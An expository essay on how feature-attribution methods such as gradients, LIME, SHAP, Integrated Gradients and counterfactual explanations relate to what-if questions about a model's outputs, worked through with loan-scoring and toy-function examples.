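# Which Feature-Attribution Methods Support Counterfactual Reasoning About a Model's Outputs

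## What it takes to answer a what-if question about a model

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs a score. A bank that uses a model to rate loan applications might send a refused applicant a large negative score for income, a smaller negative one for account balance and a slightly positive one for age. Researchers have devised many ways to compute these scores because the models, often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, are too complicated to read directly. The intended users include lenders, doctors and software developers.

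A what-if question concerns what a model would output if specific features of one input were changed in a specific way, such as whether a credit card applicant would have scored higher with a higher income. People readily take an attribution as the answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had once applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. They showed each person the feature scores for one applicant from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, and asked whether the model's rating would go up or down if a given feature increased while the others stayed the same. Four worked out an answer from the sign and size of that feature's score. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should raise them.

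Nine people is a small sample, and asking them to answer from the chart alone may have encouraged guessing. But the same reading appears in published applied papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists as one of their errors the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. It classifies this as a mistake about cause and effect in the world. The claim can also be wrong about the model, and determining when requires a precise definition of the what-if question.

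### Five questions about one applicant

A model is a function f that takes a list of feature values x and returns a number f(x). A lender using the model grants a loan if f(x) is at least a threshold t. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a simple example with two features, annual salary and bank balance. The score is the salary plus five times the balance, and the threshold is 225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so the lender refuses the loan.

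At least five different what-if questions arise about this refusal.

| Question | Put to this applicant | Answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output rise if one feature rises? | Salary up by $10,000, same balance | Yes |
| Does the output change at all? | Balance anywhere from $20,000 to $30,000, same salary | Yes, it runs from 175,000 to 225,000 |
| By how much does it change? | Balance up by $1,000, same salary | Up by 5,000 |
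| Does the decision flip? | Salary up by $10,000, same balance | No, the score stops at 210,000 |
| What if several features change together? | Salary up by $10,000 and balance up by $3,000 | The score reaches 225,000 and the lender grants the loan |

Each row names a feature or set of features, a range of change, and what stays fixed. In this model, one could leave the last two vague, because an extra dollar of salary adds one point whatever the current salary and balance. Most models in use have curves, steps and interactions, so the answer can depend on the features, the range and what stays fixed.

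Whether increasing a feature raises a model's output can depend on the size of the increase. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a credit model that might have learned that people with two to four years in their current job are good candidates and people with five or more are not. For an applicant in her first year, a little more time in the job helps and a lot more does not. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) treats the direction of the effect as a yes-or-no question about whether f(x) goes up when a particular feature goes up. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gets a definite answer by fixing a radius δ around the feature's current value, though a different δ can reverse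 that answer. The method holds every other feature fixed and compares the model's average output over values up to δ above the current one with its average over values up to δ below it.

The question of whether the output changes at all also has several answers. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates three senses in which a model f can ignore a feature. The slope of f in that feature may be zero at the point x, f may ignore the feature throughout some neighbourhood of x (a set of inputs around it), or f may ignore the feature everywhere. For smooth functions, each sense implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it. Suppose a score is flat in income from $40,000 to $60,000 and jumps at $60,000, as the output of a decision tree can. For an applicant who earns $50,000, the slope is zero and small raises do nothing, but a raise of $10,000 may change the decision.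 Similarly, a developer who worries that a diagnostic model relies on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears, but the slope describes only the effect of dimming it slightly.

Predicting how much a model's output would change requires an amount as well as a direction. When the function is curved, the effect of a $10,000 change in a feature is not ten times the effect of a $1,000 change, so a single number per feature cannot give the size of every effect.

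The decision flips only when the output crosses the threshold, and knowing one input that crosses it is not enough to know which others do. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whom a bank refuses and advises to raise her balance to $14,000. She decides to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She is assuming that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as $14,000 exactly, which Günther and colleagues call monotonicity. She is also assuming that she would still be approved when she is two years older and has a higher income, which they call stability. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and is common in this kind of work, both assumptions can fail even if the bank's advice is correct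 for the exact change it describes. As Barocas and colleagues point out, lenders also set interest rates, so a lending decision may involve several thresholds.

Joint changes are the hardest to infer, because the effects of changing each feature alone may not add up to the effect of changing them together. In another example from Barocas and colleagues, more debt lowers an applicant's score until her income passes some level, after which more debt raises it. An applicant who knows that more debt lowers her score and more income raises it still cannot tell what both together would do. The number of possible changes also grows quickly, since ten features can be changed in 1,023 combinations, even without counting how much each one changes.

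### Changing the form and changing the applicant

So far every change has been an edit to the application form. A real change in the applicant's life would change other features too. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, people who are looking for a home save 30% of their salary. If the lender changes only the salary field, to $85,000, the score is 210,000 and the applicant is still refused the loan. If she really gets a raise of $10,000, her savings grow by $3,000, the score reaches 225,000, and she gets the loan. The answer to "What if I earned $10,000 more?" therefore depends on whether the question is about the form or about her actual salary.

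The discrepancy can also hurt the applicant. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment to zero, so a person who follows the advice to earn more may be refused again. Barocas and colleagues contrast this with waiting for a raise in the same job, which increases both features and may succeed with a smaller increase in income than the advice specified.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use separate variables for a person's true features and the values fed to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but a what-if question about the model changes the inputs while leaving the person's true features as they are. The only causal fact needed to answer it is that the inputs cause the output, so one doesn't need to know how salaries affect savings. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017),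 which introduced counterfactual explanations, treats them in the same limited way, comparing a model's score to a person's belief. Whether a statement about what would have changed the belief is true depends on the believer, not on facts about the outside world. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes counterfactual explanations as always truthful about the model because they use its actual predictions.

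A real-world what-if question has no such guarantee. Answering it requires a causal account of the applicant's circumstances, and nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the raise. A further question is whether the predicted outcome itself would change. Erasing the watermark from an X-ray may lower a model's estimate of the probability of disease, but it doesn't affect the patient's health.

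An attribution method typically uses the model and some sample data, without an account of how one feature of a person's life affects another. Work on causal recourse supplies that account separately. It is therefore fair to ask an attribution method only the model-level question. This question is less ambitious, but the more ambitious one depends on it. After working out how a raise would change the applicant's features, one still needs to know what f returns for those features, which is the fifth question in the table. An explanation that misleads about f will also mislead about recourse, meaning a change that a person can make and that would turn a refusal into an approval.

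### Counterfactual fidelity

Counterfactual fidelity is the degree to which the answers people infer from an explanation match the model's actual outputs on the changed inputs. The answer to a what-if question about a model is f(x′), the model's output on the changed input x′. This standard is unusually firm because running the model gives f(x′) directly, with no need to estimate it. The result holds only for the version of the model that was run, however, and lenders routinely retrain credit models.

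Answering a question about a range of values requires running the model several times. Bilodeau and colleagues make 20 copies of an input, spread one feature's values evenly across a band around its current value (in their main results, 10% of the feature's range on either side), and determine the correct answer from the 20 outputs. Chen and colleagues likewise grade answers to the direction question against the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, apply the same standard to people, asking them to predict the model's output for an edited input.

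Fidelity belongs to an explanation together with a rule for reading it. Scores are not yet answers. A reader may take a positive score to mean that the output rises with the feature, or a score near zero to mean that the feature makes no difference, or may multiply the score by the size of the change to predict an amount. The last of these rules underlies a measure called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed and which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse. For each of many changes d to the input, one compares a predicted change with an observed one and averages the squared gap:

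infidelity = average over d of (φ · d − [f(x + d) − f(x)])²

Here φ · d stands for each feature's score times the change in that feature, summed over the features. In the two-feature loan model, scores of 1 for salary and 5 for balance correctly predict that the joint change in the table adds 10,000 + 15,000 = 25,000. Their infidelity is zero for every possible change. Scores of 75,000 for salary and 125,000 for balance account for the applicant's total of 200,000, and their signs show that more of either feature helps. But for a $10,000 increase in salary, they predict that the output rises by 75,000 × 10,000 = 750,000,000, when it actually rises by 10,000.

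Any such measure also involves a choice of test cases. Shanklin and colleagues break these measures into three parts: which changed inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the explanation on each comparison, and how to combine the judgements into one number. They compare infidelity with two measures for explanations that pick out the important words of a text. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only the chosen words remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those words are removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A good faithfulness score therefore supports a what-if reading only if it came from changes like the one the reader has in mind, so a score based on deleting half a sentence would not support a claim about a modest rise in income.

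### Reasons for not simply running the model

Bilodeau and colleagues say that once a user has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. An explanation may therefore seem unnecessary when running the model answers the question, but people still turn to explanations for three reasons.

The most obvious obstacle to answering a what-if question is lack of access to the model. Lenders keep their models private to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming them. Some companies offer simulators that let customers try changes to a credit profile, but Barocas and colleagues note that unlimited exploration would let an outsider reconstruct the model, so firms have a reason to limit it.

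Answering a what-if question about one feature takes few model runs, but searching over many features takes far more. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, and ask whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. With n randomly chosen runs on a single feature, their test never gives a false positive and detects a real effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs detect it more than 90% of the time. For ten features together, the same detection rate takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and an image has thousands of pixels.

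Finally, people want a summary. Someone with full access and a large budget would end up with a table of outputs too large for anyone to take in, and a credit applicant may not know which what-if questions to ask. Under US credit law, a notice of refusal normally lists no more than four reasons, however many features the model uses.

How much fidelity matters depends on which of these reasons applies. A developer who can run the model may treat an attribution as a hint about where to look and check it with a few runs. The refused applicant needs the explanation to be right because she has no way to check it.

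The three main families of methods summarize a model in different ways, and each leaves out different information. Local approximations, such as gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, describe the model near one input with a simpler function, usually a linear one. Shapley-based methods, of which SHAP is the best known, divide the difference between the output and a reference output among the features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. Counterfactual explanations present a modified input, usually close to the original, that changes the model's decision, but they don't score the features.

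## How local approximations and Shapley-based methods compute their scores

A single curved function shows how much the methods' scores can differ. Suppose a model has one feature x and returns g(x) = 10x − x². The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 25 at x = 5, then falls back to 0 at x = 10. An applicant with x = 6 scores 24. Moving to 7 would lower the score by 3, and moving to 5 would raise it by 1. For this applicant, the methods below give x a score of −12, −2, −1, 0, +10.7, +16 or +24, depending on the method and its settings. All of these are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Some are slopes, some are effects of removing a value, and some are shares of the difference between this output and a reference output.

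### Slopes: gradients, SmoothGrad and fitted lines

The gradient is the list of a function's partial derivatives, one per feature:

gradient score of feature j = ∂f/∂xⱼ at the input x

The gradient's entry for feature j is the rate at which the output changes when feature j moves by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier's score for a class.

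The curve's slope at 6 is 10 − 2 × 6 = −2. Moving by d changes the output by exactly −2d − d², so the slope gives the right direction for every increase but understates the fall. For decreases, the slope can give the wrong direction. Moving down to 4 leaves the output at 24, and moving down to 3 lowers it by 3, although the slope predicts a rise of 6.

Some tools multiply the slope by the feature's value, which here gives 6 × (−2) = −12. For a linear model, this product is the amount the feature adds to the total. But it is not a rate of change, and its sign depends on the sign of the feature's value.

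Gradients of neural networks can be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added noise to a photograph, so little that a person could not see the difference and the network's classification stayed the same. The partial derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely. Their remedy was to average the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad score of feature j = (1/n) × sum of ∂f/∂xⱼ at x + noise₁, …, x + noiseₙ

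The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with, so a σ that gives a clean map need not match the size of change in a reader's what-if question. They also found that dropping the signs of the gradients gave clearer maps for everyday photographs, but a map without signs cannot show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. On the curve, SmoothGrad gives −2 for any σ, because the steeper slopes on one side of 6 balance the gentler ones on the other.

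A third way to get a slope is to fit a line. The method draws inputs near x, runs the model on each, and finds the linear function that best matches the outputs:

choose b and w to minimise the average of (f(x + noise) − b − w · noise)²

The coefficients w are the scores. This method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) with continuous perturbations, also called C-LIME. Suppose the sampled inputs on the curve are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The best-fitting line is 34 − 2x, which has the same slope as the curve at 6 and is never off by more than 2 at these points. At x = 10 the line gives 14, but the model returns 0. The line also predicts that moving from 6 down to 2 would raise the output by 8, but that move would lower it by 8.

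Gradients miss steps, as with the earlier score that jumps at an income of $60,000, because the slope is zero on either side of the jump. Let h(x) be 0 below 7 and 1 from 7 upwards. At x = 6, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give zero, though moving to x = 7 changes the output from 0 to 1. A line fitted to h at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 has a slope of 0.3, which has the right sign, but it predicts 0.7 at x = 7, where the model returns 1. If the samples had stopped at 6.5, the fitted line would have been flat too.

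### Effects of removal: occlusion and LIME on present and absent features

Occlusion replaces one feature with a neutral value r and records how far the output falls:

occlusion score of feature j = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ replaced by r)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and monitored the classifier's output to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The score measures exactly how much lower the output would be if this feature had the value r and nothing else changed, but not what would happen at other values. On the curve, replacing 6 with either 0 or 10 gives a score of +24, even though the first lowers the feature's value and the second raises it. Replacing 6 with 5 gives −1.

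LIME in its original form, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also works by removal. It first splits the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input, each keeping a random selection of the components, and deletes the other words or greys out the other patches. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear function to the outputs, coding each component as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A copy at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²), so closer copies count for more. The user sets a limit on how many components the explanation may include.

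A coefficient in this fit is the average effect of a component's presence across copies that are also missing some of the other components. It doesn't measure the effect of raising a value, since a word is either present or absent. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu and LIME lists the patient's headache as evidence for it. The coefficient compares a record that mentions a headache with one that doesn't, so a doctor could not use it to predict the effect of a worse headache. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour can't be explained by which components are present. For example, selecting patches of a photograph can't show that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tone.

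It is easy to miss that the standard LIME software treats tables of numbers in the same way. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked through the default settings. The software divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature separately, then a value inside that bin. It codes the feature as 1 if the sample landed in the same bin as the applicant and 0 otherwise, and fits the linear function to these codes. When the weighting is broad, the coefficient approaches

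p/(p − 1) × (average output with feature j in the applicant's bin − average output overall)

where p is the number of bins. This works out as the average output in the applicant's bin minus the average output in all the other bins. Higher and lower bins are lumped together as "elsewhere". Suppose that the curve's feature has three bins, containing 0 and 2, 4 and 6, and 8 and 10, and that the samples take only these values. The average outputs are 8, 24 and 8, so the score at x = 6 is 24 − 8 = +16, where the slope is −2.

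The sign can mislead even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient then equals the model's weight times the following difference: the mean of the applicant's bin minus the average of the other bins' means. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 and four bins with means of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. An applicant in the bottom bin gets a coefficient of −40,000 and one in the top bin gets +40,000, though an extra dollar helps both equally. With a fifth bin at $100,000, an applicant in the middle bin gets zero whatever the weight. When Garreau and von Luxburg went from four bins to five on a linear model with ten features, every coefficient for their test input became nearly zero.

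The same analysis has two other results about how local these explanations are. Applicants in the same bins get the same scores, apart from sampling noise, even if one is about to cross a threshold and the other is not. And under its formula for the default weights, a sample that shares no bin with the applicant still counts about half as much as one that shares all of them.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) concluded in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME's coefficients on a linear model are proportional to the model's gradient. This supports LIME's selection of features, but not reading the coefficients' signs as directions of effect, because the factor of proportionality can be zero or negative. If users turn off binning, LIME fits a line to the feature values themselves, and its coefficients are slopes.

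### Shares of a gap: SHAP

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the difference between the model's output and a reference output among the input features. The reference output comes from a baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution of inputs.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. The features play the part of the partners. The method needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, meaning the model's output when only the features in S are "known". Two definitions are in use:

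- Interventional: v(S) is the average of f over the reference inputs, after overwriting their features in S with the applicant's values.
- Conditional: v(S) is the average of f over only those inputs whose features in S already match the applicant's.

The score of feature j is then

φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where p is now the number of features. In other words, put the features in some order, switch them one by one from unknown to known, and note how much the output moves when feature j's turn comes. The score is the average of this movement over every possible order. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

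With one feature, there is only one order in which to add it. If the reference values on the curve are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the outputs are 0, 16, 24, 24, 16 and 0, which average 13.3. SHAP therefore gives x = 6 a score of 24 − 13.3 = +10.7. The score is positive because 24 is an above-average output, even though the slope at x = 6 is negative because the applicant is past the peak.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average but compute it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional average. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the interventional version is the most common in practice. The two versions generally differ when features are correlated, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. For example, a model might return x₁ and ignore x₂, in data where x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. For the input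 (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Changing only x₂ would not affect the output, so the interventional version is the better guide to the model. However, it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. From here on, SHAP means the interventional version.

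For a linear model with weights wⱼ, Lundberg and Lee show that the formula reduces to

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of feature j)

The lender in the earlier example computes a score as salary plus five times bank balance, and refused an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. If the average applicant has a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $20,000, SHAP assigns −15,000 to salary and +25,000 to balance, which add up to the 10,000 points by which her score exceeds the average. Raising either would increase her score. The sign of a SHAP value depends on both the direction of the feature's effect and whether the applicant is above or below average on that feature. A value of −15,000 for salary could also come from a model that gives salary a weight of −1 and an applicant who earns $15,000 more than average.

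The credit card applicant in Xuan and colleagues' interviews reasoned that features with negative scores must have low values. In a linear model, that is correct for features with positive weights, such as salary. Debt normally has a negative weight, so a negative score means that its value is high. A reader who knows that the model is linear and what the averages are can recover each weight by dividing the score by the feature's difference from its mean, unless that difference is zero. The same division on the curve gives 10.7 / (6 − 5) = 10.7, which does not match the slope of −2.

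SHAP scores can also hide interactions between features. Suppose a model returns 1 if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and each feature is independently 1 half the time. The average output is 0.25. For the input (0, 0), whichever feature comes first in the order lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, and the second has no further effect. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a SHAP score of −0.125. But changing either feature alone would leave the output at 0, which would rise to 1 only if both changed. A model in which each feature has a small effect of its own could produce the same scores.

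### Shares of a gap: Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the features together along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to x. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ at the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

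On the curve, the average slope between 0 and 6 is 4, so the score from a baseline of 0 is 6 × 4 = +24. The score is −1 from a baseline of 5. It is 0 from a baseline of 4, because the curve rises and then falls back to the same height, even though the slope at 6 is −2. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks. A pixel that is black in the original then always scores zero, even if making it white would change the output a lot.

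"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" presents Integrated Gradients as a fix for a defect in gradients. In its example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which seems to imply that x did not contribute to the output of 1. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives x a score of 1. Whether the zero is a defect depends on the question. The gradient correctly predicts that moving x to 1.5 or 3 would not change the output, while the Integrated Gradients score correctly gives the drop of 1 that would follow if x went back to 0.

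In a second example from Sundararajan and colleagues, their method and Shapley's give different scores. The model returns the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 3).

| Method | Score of x₁ = 1 | Score of x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer their result to Shapley's, but the choice is no longer subjective when the reader has a specific what-if question. Raising x₂ from 3 to 4 would not change the output, so it would be wrong to expect an effect because SHAP gives x₂ a score of 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of zero, but this does not mean that x₂ is irrelevant, since setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

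### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that Bilodeau and colleagues define as follows. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), feature j gets the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Interventional SHAP is always both complete and linear. Conditional SHAP is complete but not linear. In the example of the copied feature, it gave x₂ a nonzero score even though the model ignores x₂.

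Integrated Gradients is linear, but it is complete only for functions that are smooth enough. The step function h has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the score for x = 8 from a baseline of 0 is zero, even though the output rises by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues report that this is not sufficient, and add the condition that the gradient must exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. For example, the function that returns the larger of two features has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two features are equal there.

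Researchers have often defended these methods by proving that no other method satisfies a given set of reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and they supply four new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set consists of linearity, completeness, a symmetry condition and the dummy axiom, under which a feature that the model never uses scores zero. The dummy axiom bears on what-if questions, but a feature that the model does use can also score zero, as happens with a baseline of 4 on the curve.

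If a model is a sum of separate functions, completeness and linearity require the score of feature j to be fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. For the curve, that is 24 minus 13.3, or +10.7. The output at x = 7 doesn't affect the score, since 7 is not among the reference values. That output is 21, but SHAP would still give +10.7 if it were 1,000. Bilodeau and colleagues build on the fact that outputs can change in this way without changing the score to prove that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at many what-if questions.

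### Eight methods as linear approximations

These methods have separate origins in calculus, image processing and the theory of cooperative games. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them nevertheless solve the same kind of problem. Each one finds the linear function that comes closest to the model over some set of altered inputs:

explanation = the linear function g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over altered versions of x

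The methods differ in how they alter the input and in how they measure the closeness of f and g. Squared error compares their outputs, while gradient matching compares their slopes.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Normal noise added to every feature, shrinking to nothing | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added to every feature | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Normal noise added to every feature | Squared error |
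| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by one random fraction between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | All features scaled by one fraction very close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, weighted by closeness to x | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error |

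In the last five rows, zero denotes the baseline. The SmoothGrad result follows because a linear function has the same slopes w everywhere, and the w with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients is their mean, which is the SmoothGrad score. C-LIME gives the same scores on average if the model is smooth. On the step function, SmoothGrad gives zero, but C-LIME fits a line that slopes upwards.

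KernelSHAP is the surprising member of the list, because Shapley values are averages over orders and seem to have nothing to do with fitting. It is an algorithm from Lundberg and Lee, who proved that a weighted linear regression on present and absent features returns the Shapley values if each set of k features out of p has the weight

(p − 1) / [(number of sets of size k) × k × (p − k)]

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fitted function to match the baseline output and the actual output exactly. In the example with two yes-or-no features, the fit must therefore equal 0.25 when neither feature is known and 0 when both are. In each of the two cases where one feature is known to be 0 and the other is still random, the true average output is 0, but the best linear fit gives 0.125. The scores are therefore again −0.125. KernelSHAP approximates how the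 output depends on which features are known, rather than on how large they are.

Han and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME fits a function of zeros and ones to a model with continuous inputs, which is not function approximation in the strict sense. They propose a test to decide which methods to trust: if the model is itself linear, with f(x) = w · x, the explanation should recover it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights wⱼ, while the other five methods return wⱼxⱼ, the weight times the feature's value. The same split appeared when they explained 100 predictions of a linear regression trained on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization. For continuous features, they recommend the methods that add noise, and for yes-or-no features, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They think none of the eight methods suits features with several separate values, such as a number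 of children.

Passing this test on a linear model doesn't guarantee anything about a curved one, as Han and colleagues prove in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in optimisation. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of x, its worst error on some other neighbourhood of x is at least d. For the curve between 0 and 10, with error measured by the absolute difference, the best linear function is the flat line at 12.5, which is off by 12.5 at both ends and at the peak, so d = 12.5.

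To prove this, we take the input where the explanation has its largest error. That error is at least d, because no linear function has a largest error smaller than d. We then use the line segment from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. For example, the line 34 − 2x was within 2 of the curve at the five points from 4 to 8, but its largest error is at x = 0, where it gives 34 and the model returns 0. Any neighbourhood that stretches from 6 down to 0 includes that error.

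The theorem rules out an explanation that suits every what-if question about a nonlinear model, but it is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the worst error, not the typical one, and the neighbourhood it constructs may contain no change that anyone would ask about. For a linear model, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying the neighbourhood.

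For what-if questions, the practical difference between the families is therefore which input changes they average over. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME average over small changes in every direction from x. Occlusion uses a single change, setting one feature to its baseline value. SHAP also sets one feature to its baseline value, but averages over cases where different sets of the other features have already been changed. Integrated Gradients averages over the points between x and the baseline. A $5,000 raise resembles the small changes much more than the changes to baseline values, unless the baseline is an applicant who earns $5,000 more.

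### The question that SHAP does answer

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an explanation to a statistic such as a mean or a p-value. Both reduce something complicated to a few numbers, which are useful only if it is clear how they relate to a question people have. Bordt et al. argue that feature attributions generally fail this test. The methods are all said to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

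SHAP measures how much of the gap between this output and the average reference output belongs to each feature, giving equal weight to every order in which the features can be revealed. On the curve, the score also has a what-if reading, since replacing x = 6 with one of the six reference values at random would lower the output by 10.7 on average. The same reading works for each feature of any model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. It fails when features interact. With the two yes-or-no features at (0, 0), replacing either one at random leaves the output at 0, and the score of −0.125 arises only because SHAP also counts the case in which the other feature is still unknown.

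Since the score is a contrast, it is only as relevant as the baseline. With a single reference value of 5, the score would have been −1 instead of +10.7. A refused applicant has little use for a comparison with the average applicant, who may also have been refused. If the lender uses only approved applicants as references, the scores divide up the gap between her and people who got the loan. They still don't show whether closing part of that gap would be enough for her to be approved.

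## Counterfactual explanations and the attributions derived from them

For a rejected application, a counterfactual explanation is an altered version that the model would approve. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the income were £45,000 and every other feature were the same. Researchers have since found several ways to turn counterfactuals into feature scores.

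### The search for the nearest different decision

Given an input x and a wanted output y′, such as the score at which a lender approves a loan, Wachter and colleagues look for an input x′ whose output is close to y′ and which is not far from x:

choose x′ to minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The function d measures the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance. If λ is small, the search may stop at an input that is close to x but gets the old decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. They also start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result, because it can settle on an input that is better than similar inputs but worse than a more distant one. Software for training neural networks can run this search by adjusting the input instead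 of the weights.

Their distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of its values from their median:

d(x, x′) = sum over features j of |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

For the earlier loan applicant, with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, Karimi and colleagues give two counterfactuals: a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary. Both score exactly 225,000, the lender's threshold. If the MAD is $20,000 for salary and $5,000 for balance, the distance is 1.25 for the salary change and 1 for the balance change, so the balance change is nearer. If the MAD for balance were half as large, $2,500, the balance change would have a distance of 2 and the salary change would be nearer, even though the model would be the same.

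Adding absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features. With the original MADs, a search that squared the scaled differences before adding them would spread the change out, raising the salary by about $9,760 and the balance by about $3,050.

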